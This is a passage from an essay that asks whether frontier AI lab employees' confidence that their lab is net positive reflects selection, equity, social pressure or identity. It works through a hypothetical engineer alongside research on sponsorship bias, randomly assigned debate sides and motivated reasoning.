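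Medical research in general shows a much smaller difference. The 2017 version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the health research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in every 100 company-funded ones would.

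Cochrane found little evidence that bad methods explain the more favourable results of company-funded studies. These studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that the usual checklists for bias miss whatever causes the difference in results.

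It did find that the written conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies. Authors have more freedom in interpreting their data than in reporting results. The experiments lead us to expect motivated reasoning where people have that freedom, but authors who knowingly flattered a sponsor would produce the same pattern.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies reached favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding. Review quality doesn't explain this difference either, because most reviews in both groups had serious weaknesses. Four industry-funded reviews are too few to show the size of the difference precisely.

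As with the cancer studies that Goldman cites, companies may simply have tested more promising drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

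Since the drugs were the same, Wyeth's choice of drug cannot explain the difference. Trial length, dose and the kind of patients enrolled explained little of it. Oostrom found that publication bias, a selection effect in which disappointing trials are less likely to be published, was important. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, five come out slightly ahead by luck, and it publishes those five and one of the others. Even if every doctor and statistician involved were impartial, a reader would see the drug win in five of the six published trials.

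This kind of bias can arise without changing anyone's beliefs, so it is weak evidence that pay distorts individual judgement. But it can mislead employees as well as outsiders. If Nell learns about her company's safety mainly from documents that its managers chose to circulate, she may assess those documents fairly and still be misled, because they are an unrepresentative sample.

### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

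Toxicologists are a better comparison for Nell, whom a lab hired to write code, than reviewers whom a tobacco company picked for their opinions. Toxicologists do technical work for many kinds of employer, and they have to judge a danger from inconclusive evidence.

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, surveyed members of the American Society of Toxicology and members of the public about the risks of chemicals. The toxicologists' views differed between industry, universities and government. Slovic later summarised the difference by saying that industry toxicologists saw chemicals as more benign than the others did. The profession was also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, so an expert who wants to believe that a chemical is safe can find respectable reasons to set aside a worrying rat study.

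The toxicologists had less reason to please an employer when answering a researcher's questionnaire than a consultant has when writing for a tobacco company, so their answers probably reflect what they believed. But we can't tell from them whether working in industry made people less worried or whether less worried people went into industry. We also can't tell who was right. University toxicologists may have been too worried, perhaps because alarming findings attract grants.

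*Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian replication, again found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer. They also varied with their gender and general outlook on society. A reader who discounts an industry toxicologist's opinion because of her job should therefore consider whether a colleague's outlook on society has influenced him as much.

### Do AI researchers' views vary by employer?

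The nearest equivalent for AI is *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of 4,260 researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared answers from universities, firms and the public sector because they expected different incentives to produce different worries.

Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as Sinclair would have predicted. Almost none of them named the environment as their biggest worry, compared with 2 per cent of researchers in universities and research organisations. But they were more likely to name job losses (9 per cent to 7) and hype (7 per cent to 4), neither of which is a convenient worry for a company that sells AI. Similar shares of industry researchers (43 per cent) and academics (47 per cent) said companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images,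 and the difference is small enough to be chance.

These differences are much smaller than those among the tobacco reviewers, and they do not all favour the employer. However, the survey groups all firms together, so a researcher at OpenAI is counted with one at a company that makes hospital software. It also had no question about whether any particular company is net positive, so it gives no figure for how the views of frontier lab employees differ from anyone else's. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and fewer than 8 per cent of those invited took part. A better survey would put the same question about a named lab to its own staff, to staff at rival labs and to engineers with no connection to either.

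### What carries over to AI labs

Having something to lose makes a person more likely to be sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong. The securitisation managers sincerely misjudged a danger they shared, and they bought houses themselves. The same could be true of Nell, even if a defender is right that she would hardly help to build something she thought could kill her, and that her work at the lab shows she has thought about the danger and found it acceptable.

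Nell's decision to stay is also weaker evidence of sincerity than a house purchase. A manager whose $1 million second home lost 30 per cent of its value could have avoided a $300,000 loss by not buying it. If Nell privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, resigning would hardly reduce the risk to her or anyone else, and she would lose her unvested shares. So she might stay whether or not she believes the company does good.

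Her other private choices would not reveal much more. If she had stopped saving for retirement, that might suggest she expects a catastrophe, but she could expect one and still think her company makes it less likely. The managers' belief was about future house prices, which people can bet on with their own money by buying or selling a home. Whether a company is net positive depends on what would have happened without it, and Nell has no comparable way to bet on that. Keeping her shares would show only that she expects the company to prosper, or that she is loyal to it.

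The managers also had much better feedback than Nell has. They could look up house prices every month, and the market proved them wrong within a few years. If a stake can mislead people who get that much feedback, we should not expect Nell's expertise to keep her from being misled on a question that may never have a clear answer.

The comparison between issuers and investors might also apply to AI labs, which employ both people who sell their models and people who look for dangers in them. A "yes" from someone whose job is to find problems should probably count for more. But mortgage issuers and investors had opposite financial interests. An investor who overrated a mortgage lost money for his firm, whereas a lab's safety testers usually hold the same shares as its sales staff.

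## Do AI lab jobs change beliefs, or do believers take the jobs?

Nearly all of Nell's colleagues may think their lab is net positive because working there convinced them, or because people who thought otherwise never applied. As with the toxicologists, a single survey of the staff couldn't show which.

### Agreement without a change of mind

Suppose that 1,000 engineers could get a job at a lab. Of these, 200 think the lab is net positive, and half of them join. Only 2 per cent of the other 800 join, perhaps because they like the salary or the research. The lab now has 100 believers and 16 others, so about 86 per cent of its staff think it is net positive on their first day, compared with 20 per cent of the engineers who could have taken the jobs. This difference comes entirely from who joined, since nobody has changed their mind or been paid yet.

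This happened without the lab screening anyone, because believers were 25 times as likely to join as everyone else. If higher pay had drawn in 80 of the others (10 per cent), believers would have made up only 56 per cent of the new staff.

An outsider learns very little from agreement that arises this way. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 engineers would be believers if the lab were net positive, and 200 if it were not. At the original rates of joining, believers would make up 94 per cent of the staff in the first case and 86 per cent in the second. If Nell's friend starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab is net positive, a "yes" from a randomly chosen new employee should raise that to 52 per cent. A "yes" from a randomly chosen member of the original thousand should raise it to 67 per cent, because twice as many of them would say yes if the lab were net positive.

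Hiring can also make the staff too optimistic on average, even if everyone reasons honestly. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent with or without the company, so the company makes no difference. The thousand engineers each estimate its effect on the risk. Their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which means that about two-thirds of the estimates are within a point of the truth. Only those who think the company lowers the risk by at least one point join. The average error among them is

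φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

where t is the threshold for joining in standard deviations, φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(t) is the proportion of people below it. With a threshold of 1, this is 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.5. The company therefore hires 159 people who think, on average, that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 points. All of them are wrong in the same direction, although the thousand engineers were right on average. With a threshold of two points it would hire only 23 people, and their average error would be 2.4 points. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

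Departures can then hide how the job changes people's beliefs. Suppose that after three years at the lab, 20 of the 100 believers have become doubters and none of the 16 doubters have become believers, leaving 80 believers and 36 doubters. If 27 of the doubters and 8 of the believers then quit, 72 of the remaining 81 employees are believers, or 89 per cent. Staff surveys at the start and after these departures would show belief rising from 86 to 89 per cent, even though the job had made people more sceptical. A survey of Anthropic's staff in November 2026 would have missed Jacob Coxon, who had already left. Unvested shares reduce this effect by giving doubters a reason to stay.

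### Why the difference matters

If selection explains why Nell's colleagues agree that the company is net positive, their agreement is poor evidence that it is, because people who disagreed were unlikely to become her colleagues. That doesn't mean any of them reasoned badly. Nell may have read both sides carefully before she applied and reached a sensible conclusion, and her reasons are as good now as they were then.

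The winner's curse gives her another reason for caution. If she learned that the thousand engineers had estimated the company's effect at zero on average, she should lower her own estimate a lot, because she disagrees with most of the people who considered the question. She would have the same reason to lower it if she had made the same estimate and then gone to work on hospital software.

Belief change is more troubling for Nell herself. If she arrived undecided and came to believe in the company without new evidence, she should trust her reasoning less.

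A belief that came before the job can still be influenced by a stake in it, though. Someone who badly wants to work at a lab has a reason to think well of it months before being paid.

### Positions assigned by chance

To find out whether a position changes beliefs, researchers need people who didn't choose it. Competitive debaters fit because organisers assign their sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their motion, such as one regretting the introduction of free movement in the European Union, and which side they would argue. Just before the debate, they privately estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accuracy.

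Before anybody knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated the facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce the bias. After the debate, the gap was 5 points on the facts and 8 on confidence. At the two online competitions, the debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, and about four-fifths of the gap remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were about half as biased on the facts, but just as biased in their confidence.

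The two sides' answers were seven points apart, and judges who had no side gave answers in between, so each side had moved about 3 or 4 points from a neutral view. If Nell's job has affected her by the same amount, she should lower her estimate from 70 per cent to 66 or 67. The results from the law students in Spamann's mock court suggest a larger correction, to 61. Schwardmann and colleagues note that their effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, perhaps partly because researchers are more likely to publish large effects. But the effect on Nell could be larger than the effect on the debaters, who change sides several times in a weekend, because she has been on the same side for three years.

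A land dispute in Argentina shows what can happen over a longer period. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland outside Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. The provincial government passed a law to compensate the owners and give the land to the families. Some owners accepted the money and others went to court, so some families received legal titles while neighbours who had arrived at the same time did not. The families could not have known in 1981 which owners would accept.

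*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared the families' answers to a 2003 survey, about 5 to 14 years after the land titles arrived.

| Answer | Families without titles | Families with titles |
|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without the support of a large group | 32% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% |
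| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 78% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. *The Formation of Beliefs*, the published version of the study by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, found that families with land titles scored 20 per cent higher on an overall index of beliefs that favour free markets.

Owning property therefore seems to have changed what these families believed, and the change lasted for years. It is harder to say whether the change made their beliefs less accurate. Their answers became similar to those of the general population of Buenos Aires, so the families without titles may have held the unusual beliefs. A family with a secure home may also have learned from experience that people can get ahead on their own. Di Tella and colleagues could not tell whether the families had learned something or had adopted beliefs that suited them.

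In *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017), Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo came closer to isolating the effect of owning shares. They recruited 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never invested in the stock market, and gave £50 to a randomly chosen group to invest over six weeks. They asked about political attitudes in what looked like a separate study, so that participants would not guess what answers the researchers expected.

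According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, participants who invested moved to the right on questions such as inequality and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 9 to 12 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and most of it remained a year later. It was largest, at 11 to 14 per cent of the gap, among people who invested real money in real companies. The researchers detected no effect among people who invested pretend money, or among those whose investments depended on American baseball teams' results.

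These comparisons suggest that playing an investment game isn't enough to change people's views, and that people need a stake in actual companies. But the participants' views did not depend much on whether they had made money. Margalit and Shayo think investing made people more familiar with the stock market and more confident that ordinary people could do well in it.

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) supports this explanation with a related experiment in Israel. The researchers randomly gave some of 1,345 voters $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian assets to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election. Trading reduced votes for parties sceptical of peace negotiations by 4 to 5 percentage points. The effect was at least as strong among people whose assets the researchers had cashed in before election day, even though they could no longer profit from the rise in share prices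 that peace tends to bring. The traders had also learned more about finance and come to see the conflict as more costly to the economy.

So Nell's shares might change her mind by changing what she pays attention to. Someone who owns part of a company follows its news, learns how it makes decisions and starts to see problems from its point of view. Some of what she gains this way is knowledge, which she may keep after she sells.

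None of these studies found a change nearly as large as the one hiring produced in the example, where believers made up 20 per cent of the candidates but 86 per cent of the staff. The largest difference among the squatters was 18 points, after several years. A job at a lab may change beliefs more than a land title does, since it comes with colleagues, a mission and often millions of dollars. But if nearly everybody at a lab thinks the lab is net positive, selection probably accounts for more of the agreement than belief change does.

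Belief change could still do a lot of damage without creating many new believers. In the example, the lab has only 16 people left to convert. The other 100 can only become more certain, and a yes-or-no survey would not detect this. An employee whose confidence rises from 60 to 95 per cent gives the same answer both times, but may be much less willing to listen to a warning.

### How frontier labs select believers

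Labs attract people who already approve of them. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that he asks these recruits to explain this to the companies they turned down, in the hope that those companies will copy the practice. Amodei has an obvious reason to describe his staff this way, and recruits have a reason to tell their new boss that they came for the mission. Still, people with offers from several labs can choose the one they think most highly of.

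Anthropic also screens candidates. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, every candidate has a culture interview, which can include a question about how they would feel if the company's stock became worthless. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* mentions reports that interviewers probe whether candidates are afraid enough of the technology. Many of Anthropic's critics fear it too, but a person who fears advanced AI and still wants to build it at Anthropic probably thinks the company makes it safer. Selecting for fear among applicants therefore also selects for belief in the company.

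Interviewers can only judge what candidates say, though, and Mills reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. Some who pass may just be good at sounding committed. Others may convince themselves as they prepare, in which case pursuing the job would start to change their beliefs before they were hired. The debaters' beliefs shifted after 15 minutes of preparing a case they had not chosen, and a candidate might spend a whole weekend rehearsing why the company's mission matters.

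Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If money is now attracting more people who don't believe in the company, the share of believers among new recruits should be falling, as it did in the example when 10 per cent of the others joined. Suppose that 56 per cent of one year's recruits were believers when they arrived, and that two years later 86 per cent of those still there were believers. Selection at hiring couldn't explain that rise, so either the job had changed people's minds or doubters had left.

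Researchers also move between labs. John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Moves like these could help show whether lab jobs change people's beliefs or attract people who already hold them. An engineer who thought better of OpenAI than of Google before she moved has acted on an existing belief. If she thought equally well of both before moving but preferred OpenAI six months after arriving, the move probably changed her mind, although she may also have learned something about OpenAI that she couldn't have known at Google.

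### Responsible people at an irresponsible company

Selection can also fill a company with decent, careful people without making the company careful. According to one argument from 2025, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, since investors lose everything in both cases. Suppose that releasing a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and delaying it has a 50 per cent chance of bankrupting the company. A company that cared only about money would release the model, even if all its employees would prefer to wait.

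Employees might not be able to stop a risky release. An engineer who refuses to work on it loses her job, and the company gives the work to somebody else. A hundred engineers who refused together could force a delay, but each of them would have to trust the other ninety-nine. People who would have refused may never have applied, or may have left after the previous release. Others may not know about the risk because a different team ran the tests. Nobody needs to plan any of this, because companies that work this way are more likely to survive than those that stop whenever somebody objects.

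This is only a possibility, and real companies are not run purely for money. Employees can also have a good reason to go along with a risky release, because if their company went bankrupt, its customers and researchers might go to a less careful rival. But people at every lab can tell themselves this, even though they can't all work for the most careful one.

Given this argument, Nell's good character shouldn't reassure her friend very much. The friend may be right that Nell and her colleagues are honest and would never knowingly put people in danger. That makes it less likely that Nell is lying, but it is much weaker evidence about what the company will do when safety becomes expensive.

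### Joe Carlsmith's record of his views

Employees rarely publish what they think of a lab before they start working there. Joe Carlsmith did so in November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith judged Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, but was "less sure than I'd like to be". His main reason was that frontier companies can do useful things that are difficult for outsiders, such as testing safety methods on the newest models, showing the public how those models misbehave, and setting industry standards. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the AI race. The industry seemed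 worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic.

He also pointed out weaknesses in this case. If Anthropic didn't exist, its staff might be doing safety research somewhere else. Having so many safety researchers at one company could itself be harmful. And he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would severely damage its business.

He gave this approval despite a bleak view of the whole enterprise. He thought this technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not yet let any of them try.

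Carlsmith also thought it could be right to work at a harmful company if one's own work there did good, so his decision did not depend on the company doing more good than harm. Some of the 16 doubters may likewise have joined to limit the damage, which makes taking a job at a lab weaker evidence of belief in it than the hiring example suggests.

He expected the job to put pressure on his judgement. He worried about spending his days in an echo chamber, coming to rely on a large salary, holding shares that would lose value if the company slowed down, and feeling informal pressure over what he wrote. He planned to keep talking to people with different views and to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. But he would not rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something that justified the change.

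A record like this helps because people often misremember what they used to think. If Carlsmith says in 2028 that he has always been confident in Anthropic, anyone can check. Readers would learn more from his reasons than from his verdict. If he became much more confident and explained that the company had delayed a profitable model for six months after a failed safety test, that would answer a doubt he had written down in advance. If he became equally confident but had no such evidence, he and his readers should suspect that the job had influenced him.

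The record is an imperfect baseline. Carlsmith wrote it after he had decided to take the job, and he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. He already owned shares in other companies that stood to gain from AI. "Double-digit" could mean 10 per cent or 90, so his estimate could change a great deal without contradicting what he wrote. A change in his views might also only reflect what happened in AI over those years, since nobody can observe what he would have thought if he had stayed at Open Philanthropy.

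### A survey that could settle it

A better test would follow many people, including some who never got the job. An independent organisation could survey everyone who applied to a lab, preferably before they began preparing for interviews, without sharing their answers with the lab. It would ask how likely they thought it was that the lab was net positive, and ask the same about its rivals. It would repeat the questions every year, including to people who had left, turned down an offer or been rejected.

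The most useful comparison would be between candidates who only just got an offer and candidates who only just missed one. The two groups should be very similar, so this would be almost as good as a lottery. Suppose that the survey found these average levels of confidence, and that a quarter of the people hired had left after three years:

| | Before applying | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and still there | 70% | 82% |
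| Hired and since left | 66% | 50% |
| Narrowly rejected | 69% | 67% |

A survey of current staff alone would show confidence rising from 69 per cent among new recruits to 82 per cent three years later. Among everyone hired, including those who had left, average confidence rose only from 69 to 74 per cent. Confidence among the rejected candidates fell by 2 points over the same period, so the job raised confidence by about 7 points. The rest of the apparent 13-point rise came mostly from departures.

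Rejected candidates might have turned against the lab out of resentment, which would make the effect of the job look larger than it is. The organisation could check this by studying people who declined an offer for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as a partner's job in another city.

It would also need to find out whether the 7 points came from bias or from better information. It could ask everybody for predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether the lab will postpone a release in the next year because of a safety problem, or keep a published commitment. If the employees' predictions were more favourable to the lab than the rejected candidates' and also more accurate, they had probably learned something by working there, but if they were less accurate, the job had probably biased them.

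## Do loyalty, status and friendship bias lab employees more than money?

Even if a survey showed that lab jobs bias people, it wouldn't show which part of the job was responsible. Nell's job gives her shares, colleagues she likes, a position that impresses people, and the sense that her work matters. She could lose any of these stakes by deciding that her company does harm. Critics usually bring up the shares, but some employees think the other stakes bias people more.

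### An employee's case against blaming equity

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in 2025, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he could lose a lot of money if he judged a model unsafe. An Anthropic employee who held equity replied on their own behalf. They thought their social and professional surroundings distorted their judgement far more than their equity did. They guessed that a choice such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect on how a person approaches these questions.

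The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, the most the company would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. The pledge had felt easy to make. They could not remember thinking about their shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They also reasoned that if their shares strongly influenced their decisions, they would put much more effort into reducing their tax bill.

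They accepted that pledged money still creates bias, because anyone who wants to fund good causes has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. But other employees held vastly more equity and wanted to fund similar causes, so giving up their own equity would have left about 99 per cent of that incentive in place. This is a good argument that one person's shares add little, but it doesn't show that money is unimportant, since it replaces a stake in one person's wealth with a stake in a huge charitable fund that depends on the same share price. Someone who expects the fund to save many lives may find it harder to want the company to slow down than someone who wants a bigger house.

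Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about money is weak evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to suspect this, but remained confident. The experiments support the objection, since the advisers in the study by Moore and colleagues badly underestimated how much their roles had affected them. The point about tax is better evidence because it concerns what the employee did rather than what they noticed. But motivated reasoning doesn't take deliberate effort the way reducing a tax bill does, so Nell could leave a tax form in a drawer for months and still check critics' footnotes more carefully than defenders'.

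The employee listed their friends, a secure high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know as sources of bias. A third commenter agreed that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing may be worse than having equity, but concluded instead that employees should turn down the equity and also plan for their colleagues' influence. This seems right. If Nell's colleagues have made her 10 points too confident and her shares have added another 2, she needs to correct for both, even though her colleagues matter more.

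### Why people come to believe what their group believes

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, offers an account of how social surroundings could have this effect. Creedal beliefs are the moral, political, religious or ideological beliefs that hold a community together. Joshi argues that people should be less confident of a belief when three things are true of it:

- Being wrong about it costs the individual almost nothing.
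- Other people scrutinise the belief, and reward or punish it.
- The evidence is too complex for anyone to check easily.

His main example is Susan, who thinks climate change is bunk. If society makes the wrong decision about the climate, the harm will be enormous, and Susan will suffer some of it. But her opinion has almost no effect on that decision, so changing her mind would make her no safer, and her friends and family may drop her if she does. By contrast, a person who wrongly thinks a daily spoonful of arsenic is healthy will be poisoned by acting on that belief, and no amount of approval from friends would make up for it.

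Susan could agree with her friends out loud and privately accept the science, but Joshi argues that people seldom manage this for long and that sincerely believing what the group believes is easier. Other people are good at detecting insincerity, saying one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable, and a pretender has to keep track of who is listening.

Joshi draws on the idea that beliefs can work as signals. People need accurate beliefs to get around in the world, but they also judge one another by what they believe. Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), an essay by the philosopher Eric Funkhouser, compares beliefs that work as signals to a peacock's tail, which makes the bird worse at surviving but better at attracting mates. A belief can likewise drift from the truth because it helps somebody get a job, make friends or show loyalty. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Daniel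 Williams similarly argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. Both think the believer is usually unaware of the motive.

It is hard to test whether belief evolved partly for this purpose, but the case against Nell requires only that her colleagues' approval affects which arguments she finds convincing.

Joshi also considers the limits of such rewards. If somebody offered you a billion dollars to believe that the earth is flat, or that 2 + 2 = 5, and could tell whether you really did, you would probably fail to collect, because the evidence is too clear to rationalise away. But when the question is which of two economic policies is better, there are reasonable arguments for each. A person can remember the layoffs that one policy would cause, forget the larger number that the other would cause, and feel that they have been fair.

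The example doesn't show that money is weaker than friendship, since nobody could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 to please their friends either. But the imaginary buyer pays the billion dollars only if the belief is real, whereas Nell's shares are worth the same whatever she thinks. Her colleagues are more like the buyer, because they can often tell whether she means what she says, and they may like her less if she doesn't. So Sinclair's charge that people believe what they are paid to believe may fit friendship better than salary.

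### Do Joshi's conditions hold at a frontier lab?

Whether a lab is net positive is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened without the lab. Other beliefs about the company are much easier to check. For example, Nell can look up whether a model failed a safety test, so Joshi's argument gives her little reason to doubt her belief about that.

It is less clear whether her colleagues scrutinise the belief. Joshi observes that someone who says aliens built the pyramids gets amused curiosity, but someone who disagrees with their own group about politics may face anger. Nell could ask herself which reaction she would get at lunch if she said the company should not exist. Anthropic asks candidates about their commitment before hiring them, which suggests that people there care what their colleagues believe.

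But labs tolerate some dissent. Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic and started work there anyway. A commenter on his post pointed out that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

These employees said that the technology is dangerous, which is different from saying that their own company makes things worse. Many of Anthropic's critics also think AI is dangerous, so saying so doesn't reveal whose side a person is on. Joshi quotes the anthropologist John Tooby, who argued that a statement any honest person might make is useless as a sign of loyalty. Anthropic's staff differ from its critics in believing that the company reduces the danger, so if colleagues punish any doubt, it is probably doubt about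 that belief.

It also matters whose approval Nell needs. Joshi advises readers to work out which groups can give or withhold the success they care about, then list the claims those groups reward. An engineer who lives with three colleagues and is married to a fourth is under much more pressure than one whose oldest friends were protesting outside the building. The second engineer can win approval for views on either side, though she may still be biased towards the views of the friends she sees most.

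The condition that being wrong does the individual almost no harm is the easiest to dispute, because Nell would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. Suppose the critic is right that the company raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, that a catastrophe would kill everybody, and that the 5,300 employees are equally responsible. Nell then adds a 1 in 530,000 chance of catastrophe. She could reasonably ignore a risk that small to her own life, but across 8 billion people it comes to about 15,000 expected deaths. So as far as her own safety is concerned, her position is like Susan's, because other people bear nearly all of the harm from her mistake.

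Unlike a voter, Nell is deciding where to work, and Joshi himself counts choosing a career among the decisions where people bear the consequences of their mistakes. But the consequences Nell bears depend on the pay, the hours and whether she enjoys the work, all of which could be excellent at a company that does harm. She could therefore be wrong about whether the company is net positive without suffering for it.

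A better reply is that Nell cares about those 15,000 people. She would be horrified to have contributed to their deaths, so she has a strong reason, which Susan lacks, to get the answer right. But she also has a strong reason to want the answer to be that she hasn't contributed. Caring about the outcome could therefore make her judgement better or worse.

The condition fits senior leaders less well. If a chief executive's decision to release a model could raise the risk by a percentage point, a mistake would add a point to his own chance of dying, which few people would call negligible. Joshi's argument is therefore weaker against leaders than against ordinary engineers, even though leaders usually have the most money and reputation at stake. But a personal stake in being right doesn't make leaders reliable, since the securitisation managers misjudged the housing market even when buying their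 own homes.

All three conditions probably hold to some degree for an ordinary engineer. Joshi would tell her to become less confident, but not to adopt the critics' view. He doesn't say how much less confident she should be.

### Identity and a table of numbers

Joshi's account predicts that people will reason worse when the right answer threatens their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with a problem that is easy to get wrong. They showed 1,111 people the results of an invented study. Some read about a skin cream and a rash, and others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. One version of the handgun results looked like this:

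| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 223 | 75 |
| Without the ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with the ban and 84 per cent of those without it, so the cities with the ban did better. The largest number, however, makes the ban look harmful. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so the cities with the ban had done worse, but the ban looked helpful at first glance.

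People were more likely to interpret the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those with more numeracy, or skill with numbers, did better on the skin cream problem, but surprisingly, they did better on the handgun problem only when the answer suited them. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided along political lines. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning ability to protect their identity. If that were true, the skills that got Nell hired would make her harder to persuade.

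The numeracy result has not replicated well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not find that numerate people were generally more biased. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, lists one independent study that reproduced the original result, six that failed to and three with mixed findings, including Persson's.

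Stagnaro and colleagues then ran their own test on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, using gun control and four other divisive topics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited people's politics. On gun control, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when they liked the answer, while the more numerate half showed no clear difference.

But identity still had its basic effect, and across the five topics people were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side. So Nell's ability is not a reason to trust her less, but the study gives her little reason to think it protects her from this bias.

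Even the basic effect may not come from a motive. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that differences in what people already believe can look just like motivated reasoning. Suppose Nell has good reasons to be 90 per cent sure that her company's method of testing models works, and an engineer at a rival lab is 50 per cent sure. Both read a study whose result is three times as likely if the method doesn't work. Nell should now be 75 per cent sure that it works, and the rival engineer 25 per cent. They have reached opposite conclusions that each suit their own employer, but both have reasoned correctly. Similarly, the numerate people in the original experiment may have been relying more on what they already believed about guns, rather than defending their politics.

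Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for what participants already believed about each topic. Identity still made a difference of 8 points, and existing beliefs made a separate difference of 6. This is decent evidence that identity has its own effect, although the adjustment may not capture everything that Democrats and Republicans believed beforehand.

Making the evidence clearer also weakens the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly in one experiment, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially in another. The experiments on money similarly found that a stake had the least effect when the evidence was clear. So Nell's shares and friendships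 probably influence the same kinds of judgement, and neither would often make her misread a plain test result.

These studies measured political identity, which people may have held since childhood, and none compared its effect with that of money. The closest thing to a comparison is Moore and colleagues' study of company valuations, in which advisers on a flat fee were about as biased towards their clients as those who stood to earn more. This supports the Anthropic employee's view, but only for payments of a few dollars.

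### How a mission raises the stake

An engineer who decides that her bank does more harm than good can tell herself that it's only a job. That is much harder for an engineer who joined a lab to make AI safer. If she concludes that the lab has made AI more dangerous, she also has to accept that she has spent years contributing to what she most wanted to prevent.

Such a belief can reassure the believer as well as impress other people. Funkhouser's book project *The Signaling Mind* proposes that some beliefs are signals to oneself. Believing that the lab does good might reassure Nell that she is a good person, and she would want that reassurance even if she had no colleagues to please. Giving up the belief also gets harder over time. After one year she would have to regret a year's work, and after five she might also have to regret persuading two friends to join.

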